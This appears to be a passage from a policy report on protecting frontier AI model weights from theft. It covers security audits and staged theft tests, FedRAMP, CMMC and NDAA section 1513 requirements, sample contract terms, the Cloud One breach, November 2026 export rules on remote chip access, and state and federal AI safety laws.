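An audit shows that an assessor found certain controls in certain systems at a certain time. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits are snapshots, while AI systems change constantly. If a dangerous setting is in place for two weeks, an inspection on one random day of the year has only a 4% chance of happening during that period.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
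|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The listed controls existed within the scope and dates | Excluded systems, and attacks the standard ignores |
| Configuration review | Settings and software versions match a secure list | Stolen accounts, unknown flaws, harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Penetration test | Testers with stated skills, time and access found no way in | Routes they could not or did not try |
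| Staged theft exercise | Staff and systems stopped an attempt to remove a model-sized file | Methods the exercise team did not use |

Configuration reviews can be automated and run daily. Penetration tests take more skill, and finding no flaws is weak evidence of security if the testers had only two days and could not touch the management plane. SemiAnalysis's examination of rented clusters combined elements of both. The $168 runs against the UK's simulated network suggest that AI models have made repeated tests much cheaper, but an operator must confine the testing model before using it.

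A staged theft is the test closest to the event the operator fears. The exercise team receives an ordinary researcher's account and tries to remove a decoy file that has the size and protection of the real weights but contains random numbers. Only a few managers know about the exercise, and they record when the first alarm goes off, when someone acts on it and how much data has left by then. If the response takes an hour, a thief using a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could remove 4.5 terabytes, more than enough for a whole one-terabyte model. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the thief would get 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of that model.

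Realistic exercises expose weaknesses that response plans and checklists don't, according to *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity. The exercises also disrupt normal work and can break systems, so operators may run only a few. Even if a defense catches all five attempts in five exercises, that result is statistically consistent with missing up to 45% of similar attempts. Exercises are mainly useful for the faults they reveal, and a provider that reports a failure and its repair has given better evidence than one that reports only successes.

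### Evidence to ask a provider for

A provider may reasonably refuse to hand over a full penetration report, since a thief could use it. It can let the buyer read the report under supervision or speak with the testers. The buyer should ask for:

- the complete audit report, with its scope, dates and exceptions, and confirmation that it covers the site and management plane the buyer will use
- sample records of storage reads, BMC logins and firmware versions for one rented server, and the names of the roles that can delete them
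- the latest configuration results for the same type of cluster, and permission for the buyer to run its own checks
- the skills, time and starting access of the last penetration testers, what they found and proof that the repairs worked
- the results of a staged theft, including the time to the first alarm, the time to cut access and the amount of data that left
- installation times for the last five urgent patches, with any outages they caused and the time needed to restore service
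- a list of flaws in the provider's own services that it repaired in the past year without customer action, including those without CVE numbers
- a written incident plan that states who can stop a training run, how soon the buyer will hear of an intrusion and which records it will receive

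## Writing security requirements into federal contracts

A private buyer can ask a cloud provider for evidence of its security and choose another if the evidence is poor. The US government buys so much that it can put the same demand into thousands of contracts without regulating the whole industry. It already does this through three schemes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services that federal agencies use. The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level, and its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors' own computers.

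The government designed all three schemes to protect its own information. A developer's weights usually belong to the developer, so the schemes protect them only where they are stored alongside federal data. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 covers the model itself, but it has no effect on contractors until the Defense Department writes it into contract terms.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | Does it reach the training cluster? |
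|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that handle federal data | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP or an agency | Only if the cluster is likely to handle or affect that data |
| Impact levels | Cloud services that handle military data | An independent assessor and the Defense Information Systems Agency | Usually not, if the cluster holds no military data |
| CMMC | Contractors' systems that hold certain government information | Mostly the contractor itself, since July 2026 | Only if that information is on the cluster |
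| Section 1513 | AI that the Defense Department acquires, including weights, code and data | The act leaves this open | Probably |

### What FedRAMP certifies

The most important FedRAMP rule for AI is the one on scope. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment every resource that will probably handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A serving cluster that answers an agency's prompts is clearly in scope. The cluster where the developer trained the model is usually out of scope because it never held federal data.

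The provider draws the boundary and has little reason to include the training cluster. One could argue that the cluster belongs in scope because a saboteur there might corrupt the answers agencies later receive. The risk of weight theft is a weaker argument, since stealing a copy of the weights leaves the agency's data untouched.

Fine-tuning a model on an agency's records changes this, because the machines that do the fine-tuning handle federal data. For other training clusters, the agency can ask the provider to describe them in a supplement to its certification package. FedRAMP allows this if the provider clearly marks the material as uncertified.

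Before buying a cloud service, an agency can check which systems its FedRAMP assessment covered. OpenAI, for example, lets agencies review the assessed scope and supporting evidence for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which both have FedRAMP Moderate status. OpenAI serves agencies from a dedicated FedRAMP environment, so the certification provides evidence about that environment but little about the rest of the company.

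FedRAMP introduced new rules in mid-2026, and buyers will see both old and new labels for several years. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the Low, Moderate and High levels have become Classes B, C and D. Class A is a temporary class for providers that plan to reach a higher one. FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report as the basis for a Class A application, and a provider with a federal customer has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. An agency with sensitive data should not accept Class A.

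There are also two routes to a FedRAMP certificate. The older route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on June 11, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Under the newer route, 20x, FedRAMP certifies services directly. Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together* notes that this removes the need for an agency sponsor, a requirement that had kept many providers out of the federal market.

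Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that providers now largely define and justify their own methods of securing a service. This freedom suits AI clusters, where conventional controls often fit badly, but it means two Class C services may be secured very differently. Buyers should therefore read the assessor's summary, which FedRAMP expects to include what failed or remained in dispute.

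FedRAMP also stopped calling its approval an "authorization". Its *What's Changing in 2026* explains that too many people had taken the word to mean a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole government. Each agency still has to decide whether a service is safe enough for its purpose.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

Military buyers use a separate scale of impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that the government restricts but does not classify. Level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and it requires stronger separation from customers outside the government. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants a cloud service a provisional authorization,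 and the official responsible for each military system then decides whether to use the service.

Precision Federal's *FedRAMP 20x*, a vendor's guide, lists Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI at levels 4 and 5. Through Bedrock, agencies can use Anthropic's Claude in Amazon's government regions. The level 5 label covers the service in those regions and is not evidence of how secure the cluster where Anthropic trained Claude is. According to the guide, new model versions reach the government regions weeks to months after the commercial ones, so one drawback of the protection is that agencies use older models.

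### CMMC and its suspension

CMMC applies to contractors' own systems. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements for protecting information that a company receives or produces under a federal contract. Level 2 has 110 requirements, taken from NIST SP 800-171, for protecting controlled unclassified information. A developer that trains a commercial model on public data may have neither kind of information on its training cluster, in which case CMMC does not apply there.

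On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have introduced outside assessments four months later. The department must also remove the requirement for outside assessments from current contracts. Contractors instead assess themselves, every year at Level 1 and every three years at Level 2, and the department conducts selected assessments of its own. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) stresses that contractors must still protect data and report incidents.

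Cost was the main reason for the suspension. Troutman Pepper Locke cites a Small Business Administration estimate of about $593,800 per small firm for certification. If that covered three years, it would equal about 10% of the revenue from a $2 million-a-year contract, but 0.1% for a company with $200 million a year in defense work.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also doubts that the assessments measure the right thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, as quoted in SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform*. Arrington (2026), one of her predecessors, disagrees, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

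A check every three years soon goes out of date, as Davies rightly says, but a self-assessment on the same schedule does so just as fast, and the company has an incentive to grade itself generously. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of over 1,100 responses supported the pause. That is weak evidence that the assessments were useless, because most came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments.

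A company that exaggerates in its self-assessment takes on some legal risk. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* notes that a signed affirmation is a formal representation to the government. The Defense Department's reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Section 1513: security for the model itself

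Section 1513 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, enacted in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework must cover a model's weights, source code, training data, evaluation software and the details of its underlying methods. It therefore covers a thief's two main targets, the finished model and the knowledge of how to build it.

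The requirements apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. This clearly includes a cloud provider that hosts a model for the department. But if the developer has the contract and rents its machines from a cloud provider, that provider may have no agreement with the department. To cover the provider, the contract rules would have to make the developer pass the requirements on to it.

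The meaning of "acquired" is also unclear for a model that the department uses only through a subscription. A broad reading would cover the training cluster, because the act includes components from the whole development process. Under a narrow reading, a developer could claim that the department had acquired only a service. The department should settle this in the contract rules, since much of the most capable AI is available only as a service.

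The act lists dangers the framework must address, including insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, but doesn't specify walls, locks or encryption methods. It also requires continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, weapons and military command. That level of protection is probably closer to SL4 or SL5 than to ordinary commercial practice, although the act doesn't use RAND's scale.

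The department also has to weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, and to fit each requirement to the task a company performs. A company that stores an encrypted backup would not need the same controls as one that trains the model. This is sensible, but it lets every contractor argue for a lighter rule. The harm from a delay is easy to estimate, whereas the benefit of a requirement is harder to estimate because the theft it guards against might never have happened.

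The act requires the Secretary to put the framework into practice by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which contains the department's standard contract clauses, or by taking similar action. The framework should also extend existing programs such as CMMC as far as feasible. The suspension of CMMC complicates that, because the department would be adding strict AI requirements to a program it is trying to lighten.

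### How far the department has got

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The section requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. The law firm warns that CMMC, which began as a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense act, took years to become a working program. Its first phase began in November 2025, almost six years after the act became law. At the same pace, contractors would face the AI requirements in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for the most capable attackers.

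Section 1512 of the same act covers the department's own practices. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, a deadline that also fell on June 16. The policy must address threats such as malicious code in saved model files, tampering, jailbreaks and the copying of a model through its answers. A review due by August 31 was to cover current practices, gaps in protection and any new powers the department needs.

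The status update and the review go to committees of Congress, and the act does not require their publication, so the lack of a public copy would not show that the department missed a deadline. It is more practical for a contractor to check whether the DFARS contains a new clause on AI security. Congress passes a defense act nearly every year, so the contractor should also check whether the fiscal 2027 act amends section 1513 or adds a deadline.

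Anyone writing these requirements should read the enacted text rather than rely on summaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, although they appear in section 1513. It also describes section 6601, which directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states. That guidance could supply much of the technical detail that section 1513 lacks.

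### Civilian clauses and high-security data centers

Civilian agencies have no equivalent of section 1513. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many government-wide contracts, has sought comments on a draft clause for safeguarding data in AI systems. Agencies should check the clause's current status before copying it into a contract. The White House budget office has issued two memos on buying AI, M-25-22 and M-26-04. AI CERTs links the need for such rules to privacy and to dependence on a single supplier, which are different problems from weight theft.

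FedRAMP has tried offering faster authorization in return for security commitments. In August 2025, GSA announced that FedRAMP would prioritize AI services for federal workers (GSA, 2025). To qualify, providers had to guarantee that nothing a model learned from a customer's data would leave that customer's environment without permission. They also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. A faster route to federal sales may persuade a developer to accept a term that a single agency could not impose.

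The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers that would serve the military and intelligence agencies. It assigned the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST, among others. Such standards could fill the gap between FedRAMP and the unfinished SL5 draft, but the plan does not bind contractors. An agency would still have to require the standards in a contract and pay for compliance.

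### Terms for a model contract

Suppose an agency pays a developer $10 million a year for three years to fine-tune a frontier model on the agency's records and serve it. The developer rents its machines from a cloud provider. The agency could ask for the following terms, which its lawyers would have to turn into formal clauses.

> *Scope.* These terms cover every system that holds the agency's data or the fine-tuned weights, including checkpoints, backups and the management plane.

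The cheapest choice is to cover only the serving cluster, which may already have a certificate. Adding the fine-tuning cluster may force the developer to move that work into its government environment. Covering the cluster where the original model was trained would cost far more, and if the model is already finished, it would be too late to prevent theft or sabotage during training. Covering that cluster makes sense mainly for a model the government commissions, or one whose theft would endanger national security.

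> *Security level.* The developer will protect the weights against criminal groups, industrial spies and its own employees, and will list the measures it relies on.

This is SL3 in plain words. The agency could instead ask only for a FedRAMP class or an impact level. Either would be easier to verify, but both concern the agency's data more than the model weights. SL4 would add protection against leading state groups, but few suppliers could credibly promise it, and the agency would probably get newer models later.

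> *Customer separation.* No other customer will use the agency's servers. The developer will list all networks, storage and management systems that other customers share.

Virtual machines on shared servers cost less than dedicated servers. At $3 per chip-hour, a dedicated server with eight accelerators costs about $210,000 a year. If an agency uses it for 50 hours a week, about $148,000 of that pays for idle time. The agency could reduce this waste by sharing servers with other federal agencies. A separate management plane adds further cost and is worth requiring for the most sensitive models.

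> *Access.* Two people must approve any export of the weights. The developer will give the agency a current list of everyone who can read the weights, including any of the cloud provider's staff.

The agency could also hold one of the decryption keys. That prevents the developer from exporting the weights on its own, but the agency then needs staff who can respond at night when a server fails. Compliance is easier to check if the contract restricts access to US citizens, but that restriction shrinks the pool of engineers and does not stop a citizen from selling access.

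> *Incident notice.* The developer will notify the agency within one hour of finding signs of unauthorized access to its data or the weights, and will send updates until the investigation ends.

The clause has to mention the weights because FedRAMP's notification rules cover incidents that may affect agencies, which may not include a theft of weights. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires Class C providers to notify affected parties, but FedRAMP only recommends this for Class A. An April 2026 proposal, described in Mondaq's *Leveling Up*, gave Class D providers 15 minutes to one hour, and Class C providers one hour to one business day, depending on the impact. A one-hour limit requires someone on duty at all times, which takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A small developer may prefer to pay a monitoring company or negotiate a longer limit.

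> *Testing rights.* The agency may test the environment twice a year and after any major change, with testers of its choice. One test each year will be an attempt to remove a decoy file the size of the weights.

Accepting the developer's own reports takes almost no effort but lets the developer choose what to test. Independent tests take staff time and could disrupt other customers, so the contract should state which systems are off limits and who can stop a test. The Defense Department has its own teams for these tests, and section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 act limits its ability to eliminate some of them.

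> *Subcontractors.* Every company that can access the data or the weights must accept these terms. The developer will name them all and get the agency's consent before adding another.

A large cloud provider may refuse to change its standard contract for one customer's $10 million project. The developer would then have to pay more, find another provider or add its own protection, such as confidential computing. The agency could instead settle for a list of subcontractors, without the right to approve them. This would be cheaper and would at least reveal an outside provider like the one behind Fireworks' second breach.

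> *Remedies.* If the developer breaks these terms, the agency may suspend the service, withhold payment, take copies of the security records and move its data elsewhere at the developer's expense.

The agency could also demand compensation for stolen weights, but the developer would raise the price to cover the risk or limit its liability, perhaps to one year's fees. Even a $10 million payment would not undo the theft. The rights to obtain records and to leave the contract quickly are probably worth more, provided the agency has another service to move to.

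### The Cloud One breach

On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that a break-in at the US Air Force's Cloud One platform could endanger a wide range of tactical, personnel and logistics data (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). One source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software that coordinates the rest of the platform. The Air Force had neither confirmed nor denied the breach when Rees examined the reports that day in *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (2026).

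*Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026) says that the platform, Cloud One, runs on infrastructure from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Technicians noticed malicious activity during a system upgrade within roughly the month before the article. It is unclear when the breach began, whether anyone stole data, and whether the flaw was in custom software or a commercial product.

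The reports do not give the impact level of the affected systems, so we can't conclude from them that a particular level failed. But they show why a buyer should ask which layer an approval covers. An approval for Amazon's cloud covers what Amazon operates, but Cloud One's control plane sits above four companies' clouds and needs its own assessment. An intruder who controls that layer may be able to send valid commands to the machines below it, even if those machines are secure.

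The way technicians found the intruder is also worrying, because it suggests that routine monitoring had missed the activity. An authorization means that somebody assessed a set of controls and an official accepted the remaining risk, so the system may still have unknown flaws, and staff may not notice when someone exploits one.

Deutscher reports that the Air Force's response also blocked updates to applications already on the platform, which left staff unable to fix a new batch of serious flaws. A contract for a shared platform should therefore require a separate, tested way to install urgent patches when the control plane is unavailable. Maintaining it costs money and adds another entry point to protect, so the operator should keep it closed except in an emergency.

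### What buying power can't do

Strict terms are hardest on small companies. A large cloud provider can spread the cost of compliance over many contracts, but a specialist with one federal customer may decide not to bid. Conflicting standards make this worse. CGP (2026), a contractors' group, fears that the Defense Department will not accept FedRAMP's new Class C in place of the Moderate level that its contract rules require. Accepting one assessment for the same kind of data would save small companies money without lowering the standard. The government could also pay for a shared secure environment for several small developers, though a breach there would affect all of them.

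Companies of every size risk treating security requirements as a box-ticking exercise. A contractor can satisfy all 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 and still leave a model checkpoint on a training cluster that the assessment did not cover. FedRAMP's new rules add hundreds of items to each independent assessment, and FedRAMP expects most of them to be quick and simple to check. The result may be a long report with little information about the few controls that would stop a thief. An agency can counter this by paying for fewer documents and more tests, but it needs staff who understand the results.

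Crowell & Moring expect the Defense Department's purchases to influence the wider market and perhaps create a de facto standard for AI security. This seems likely for controls that are cheaper to apply everywhere than to maintain for one customer, such as signed firmware, but less likely for expensive ones. If better protection for a training cluster cost $200 million, a developer would not buy it to win a $30 million contract, and could build a separate government environment instead. Agencies that pooled their demand would have more influence, as long as the developer wanted their business.

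Contract requirements also cannot cover a model that the government does not buy. A model that a developer keeps to automate its own research, which is the main case in the SL5 draft, falls outside FedRAMP, the impact levels and section 1513, however dangerous its theft would be.

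## Regulating providers through export controls, customer checks and safety laws

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so the government has to regulate if it wants to protect a model it never buys or control which foreign companies rent American chips. US rules so far mostly govern who may use advanced chips and what developers must publish about safety. No federal rule seems to set standards for keeping intruders out of private AI data centers in general.

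### The export rule of November 2026

For years, a US company needed a license to ship advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

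The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows this gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A company needs a license if all of the following are true:

- It exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new user or use within a foreign country.
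- It has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
- The data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to such customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the chips under export categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced accelerators and computers that contain them, along with related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control. The embargoed group has more than 20 members, including China, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centers in those countries. BIS's text is broader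 because it covers data centers "wherever located" and applies based on where the customer has its headquarters.

Under US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider can't protect itself by not asking who owns a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns them indirectly. A provider that investigates properly but is still deceived by a convincing front company may lack the knowledge that triggers the export-control requirement, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well these checks detect front companies.

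The requirement also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If an overseas data center starts serving an affected customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it took no part in the original purchase. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A customer could claim this exemption and train a language model instead, and the provider would have to detect this from signals such as power use.

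The rule appears not to cover chips installed in the United States, because it applies only when chips move to or within a foreign country. A US data center could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company.

A second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the final customer is. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this part if the exporter files reports, but they still need a license to serve large Chinese customers.

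### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. TPP measures a theoretical peak. Dividing 15,800 by 16 bits gives roughly 990 trillion operations per second, of which a training run might usefully achieve 400 trillion. In 100 days, 760 chips would therefore perform:

760 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations

The table compares this with three other amounts. The third row shows an exception for small purchases in a January 2025 rule, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes. The exception limited how much a customer could buy in a year, so that amount is only roughly comparable.

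| Amount of computing | TPP | H100s | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seferis and Fist's suggested limit for tracking a job | 4.6 million | 290 | 10^24 |
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 760 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Small purchases under the 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Run of 10^26 operations | 458 million | 29,000 | 10^26 |

A customer who stayed just below the threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is low enough to prevent a frontier training run in any one data center. It does much less to stop someone from running a stolen model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on two servers with eight H100s each, so 760 chips could run more than 40 copies of it.

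The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance work and replicate data as one. Three linked sites that each provide 300 H100s to a Chinese customer together exceed the limit, at 14.2 million TPP. If the sites are not linked, each provides only 4.7 million. It is less clear whether the threshold applies when unrelated providers own the sites and the customer connects them with its own software. The providers might not know about one another, a problem that Seferis and Fist's shared records would address.

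The limit may apply to each customer separately or to a provider's customers combined. BIS's summary refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses the plural "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be under the limit separately but over it together. Until BIS clarifies this, counting them together is safer.

### Existing services, model weights and security

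Data centers that already provided this much computing to affected customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then may not be enough. BIS accepts comments until January 19, so providers have little reason to expect a higher threshold before the deadline.

Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first asking for comments. Some companies may challenge BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier services. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable" and says a provider could reply that it had relied on the 2009 opinion.

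The same rule removes export category 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the category in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Removing the category hardly affects theft, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement. It matters more for a developer that wants to serve its model from an overseas site, because the government could have used the license application to ask how the site would protect the weights.

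The November rule does not appear to require any protection against intrusion. Its checks concern who the customer is, so a data center could pass them all while leaving its baseboard management controllers open to tenants. BIS decides license applications case by case, so it could make security a condition of individual licenses.

### Customer checks in the United States

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed customer checks that would have covered data centers in the United States. The proposal would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and record details such as names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough program for deterring abuse could have applied for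 an exemption from the identity checks.

A January 2021 executive order called for the proposal's identity checks, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for its reports on AI training. President Trump rescinded the second order on January 20, 2025. As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not seem to have issued a final rule. US providers must still refuse to serve people on sanctions lists, but no general federal rule requires them to verify every foreign customer as the proposal described.

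The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Commerce Department firmer legal authority. It would add "remote access" to the activities that export law can control, alongside shipping an item abroad. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Chips in a US data center could therefore be covered. The act would let the department write rules and punish violations, after informing two committees of Congress, but would not itself ban any particular rental.

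The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. It does not seem to have become law since.

Congress may act on chips through the annual defense bill instead. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the text on December 8 and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) names the three chip measures in the bill, which do not include the Remote Access Security Act. The text runs to more than 4,000 pages, so a provider should also check the final version for remote access provisions.

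### What state laws require of developers

Three states have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unpublished weights from theft and tampering by outsiders or their own staff. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

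SB 53 lets developers choose how to protect their models. A company that published a plan to meet SL2 could comply, even if a foreign intelligence service could easily steal its model. Publication still helps, because customers can compare plans and the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its plan.

Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy who secretly copied a frontier model would probably not trigger a report, although this is the event the government most needs to hear about.

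New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will be more useful for security if auditors test the defenses rather than only compare a company's conduct with a plan the company wrote.

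These laws bind developers, so they generally don't cover a cloud provider that only rents out machines. A provider that also trains frontier models has duties for its own models, but not for its customers' models. The laws affect providers mainly through their contracts with developers. A developer can't truthfully describe how it protects its weights, or report an intrusion within 72 hours, unless its provider promises to tell it what happens on the management plane.

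The EU's AI Act is stricter about security. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must comply another way. Companies that sign choose a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is close to SL3. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The act's duties also fall on the developer, but a separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, sets security and reporting duties for cloud and data center companies.

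### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

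The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework. It would let a developer ask whether its model counts and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The developer and the government can choose the partners together.

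Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the access that developers give the government, but the framework sets no security conditions for developers' own data centers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. The framework could also concentrate sensitive details about many models in federal systems, which would attract attackers. The same analysis notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer that stays out of the framework could still face government restrictions on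 its model.

A related memorandum, NSPM-11, followed on June 5 and directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing, research and technical support. Such work is closer to what a data center needs than a review of finished models is, but it also relies on cooperation.

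### Options for a federal rule

Congress could go further in several ways, and some need less new law than others.

| Option | Legal authority | Gap it would fill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security standard | Conditions on export licenses for overseas sites; a new act for most US sites | Models that the government does not buy | Upgrades, audits and slower research |
| Incident reporting | A 2022 act on critical infrastructure, if its rule covers AI data centers; otherwise a new act | Thefts and near misses that hurt nobody at first | Staff time, and the risk that reports leak |
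| Licensing of large sites | Export law abroad; a new act at home | Badly protected sites that would open anyway | Delay |
| Liability | Mostly state courts; a new act for a national rule | Harm that falls on outsiders | Insurance and lawsuits |
| Subsidy | Existing research programs, with money from Congress | Protection that no single company would pay to develop | Public money |

### A mandatory standard

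A standard would address the problem IAPS identifies, which is that a company does not bear all the harm from a breach. Renting 20,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs about $526 million a year. A standard that added 5%, or $26 million, to that cost would be worth the money to society if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 2.6 percentage points. If the company bore only $200 million of that loss, the chance would have to fall by 13 points for the same spending to make sense to its shareholders.

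Developers can object that a government standard would be outdated before it took effect, and that staff would work through a checklist instead of thinking about attackers. CMMC's troubles make this a serious concern. A better standard would name the attackers a site must withstand and require regular simulated thefts, leaving most of the methods to the operator. IAPS suggests starting with a baseline of current best practice and adding protection against states later. That seems workable up to about SL3, because there is enough experience at that level to write sensible requirements. Making SL5 compulsory would be premature while its standard is an early draft and some of the hardware does not exist.

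After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still waiting for committee action in August, and it does not seem to have become law.

### Incident reporting

OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and decided not to tell the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. IAPS uses this case to argue for sharing both incidents and near misses. A single company is badly placed to judge this because it sees only attacks on its own systems, while the government may have seen the same methods elsewhere.

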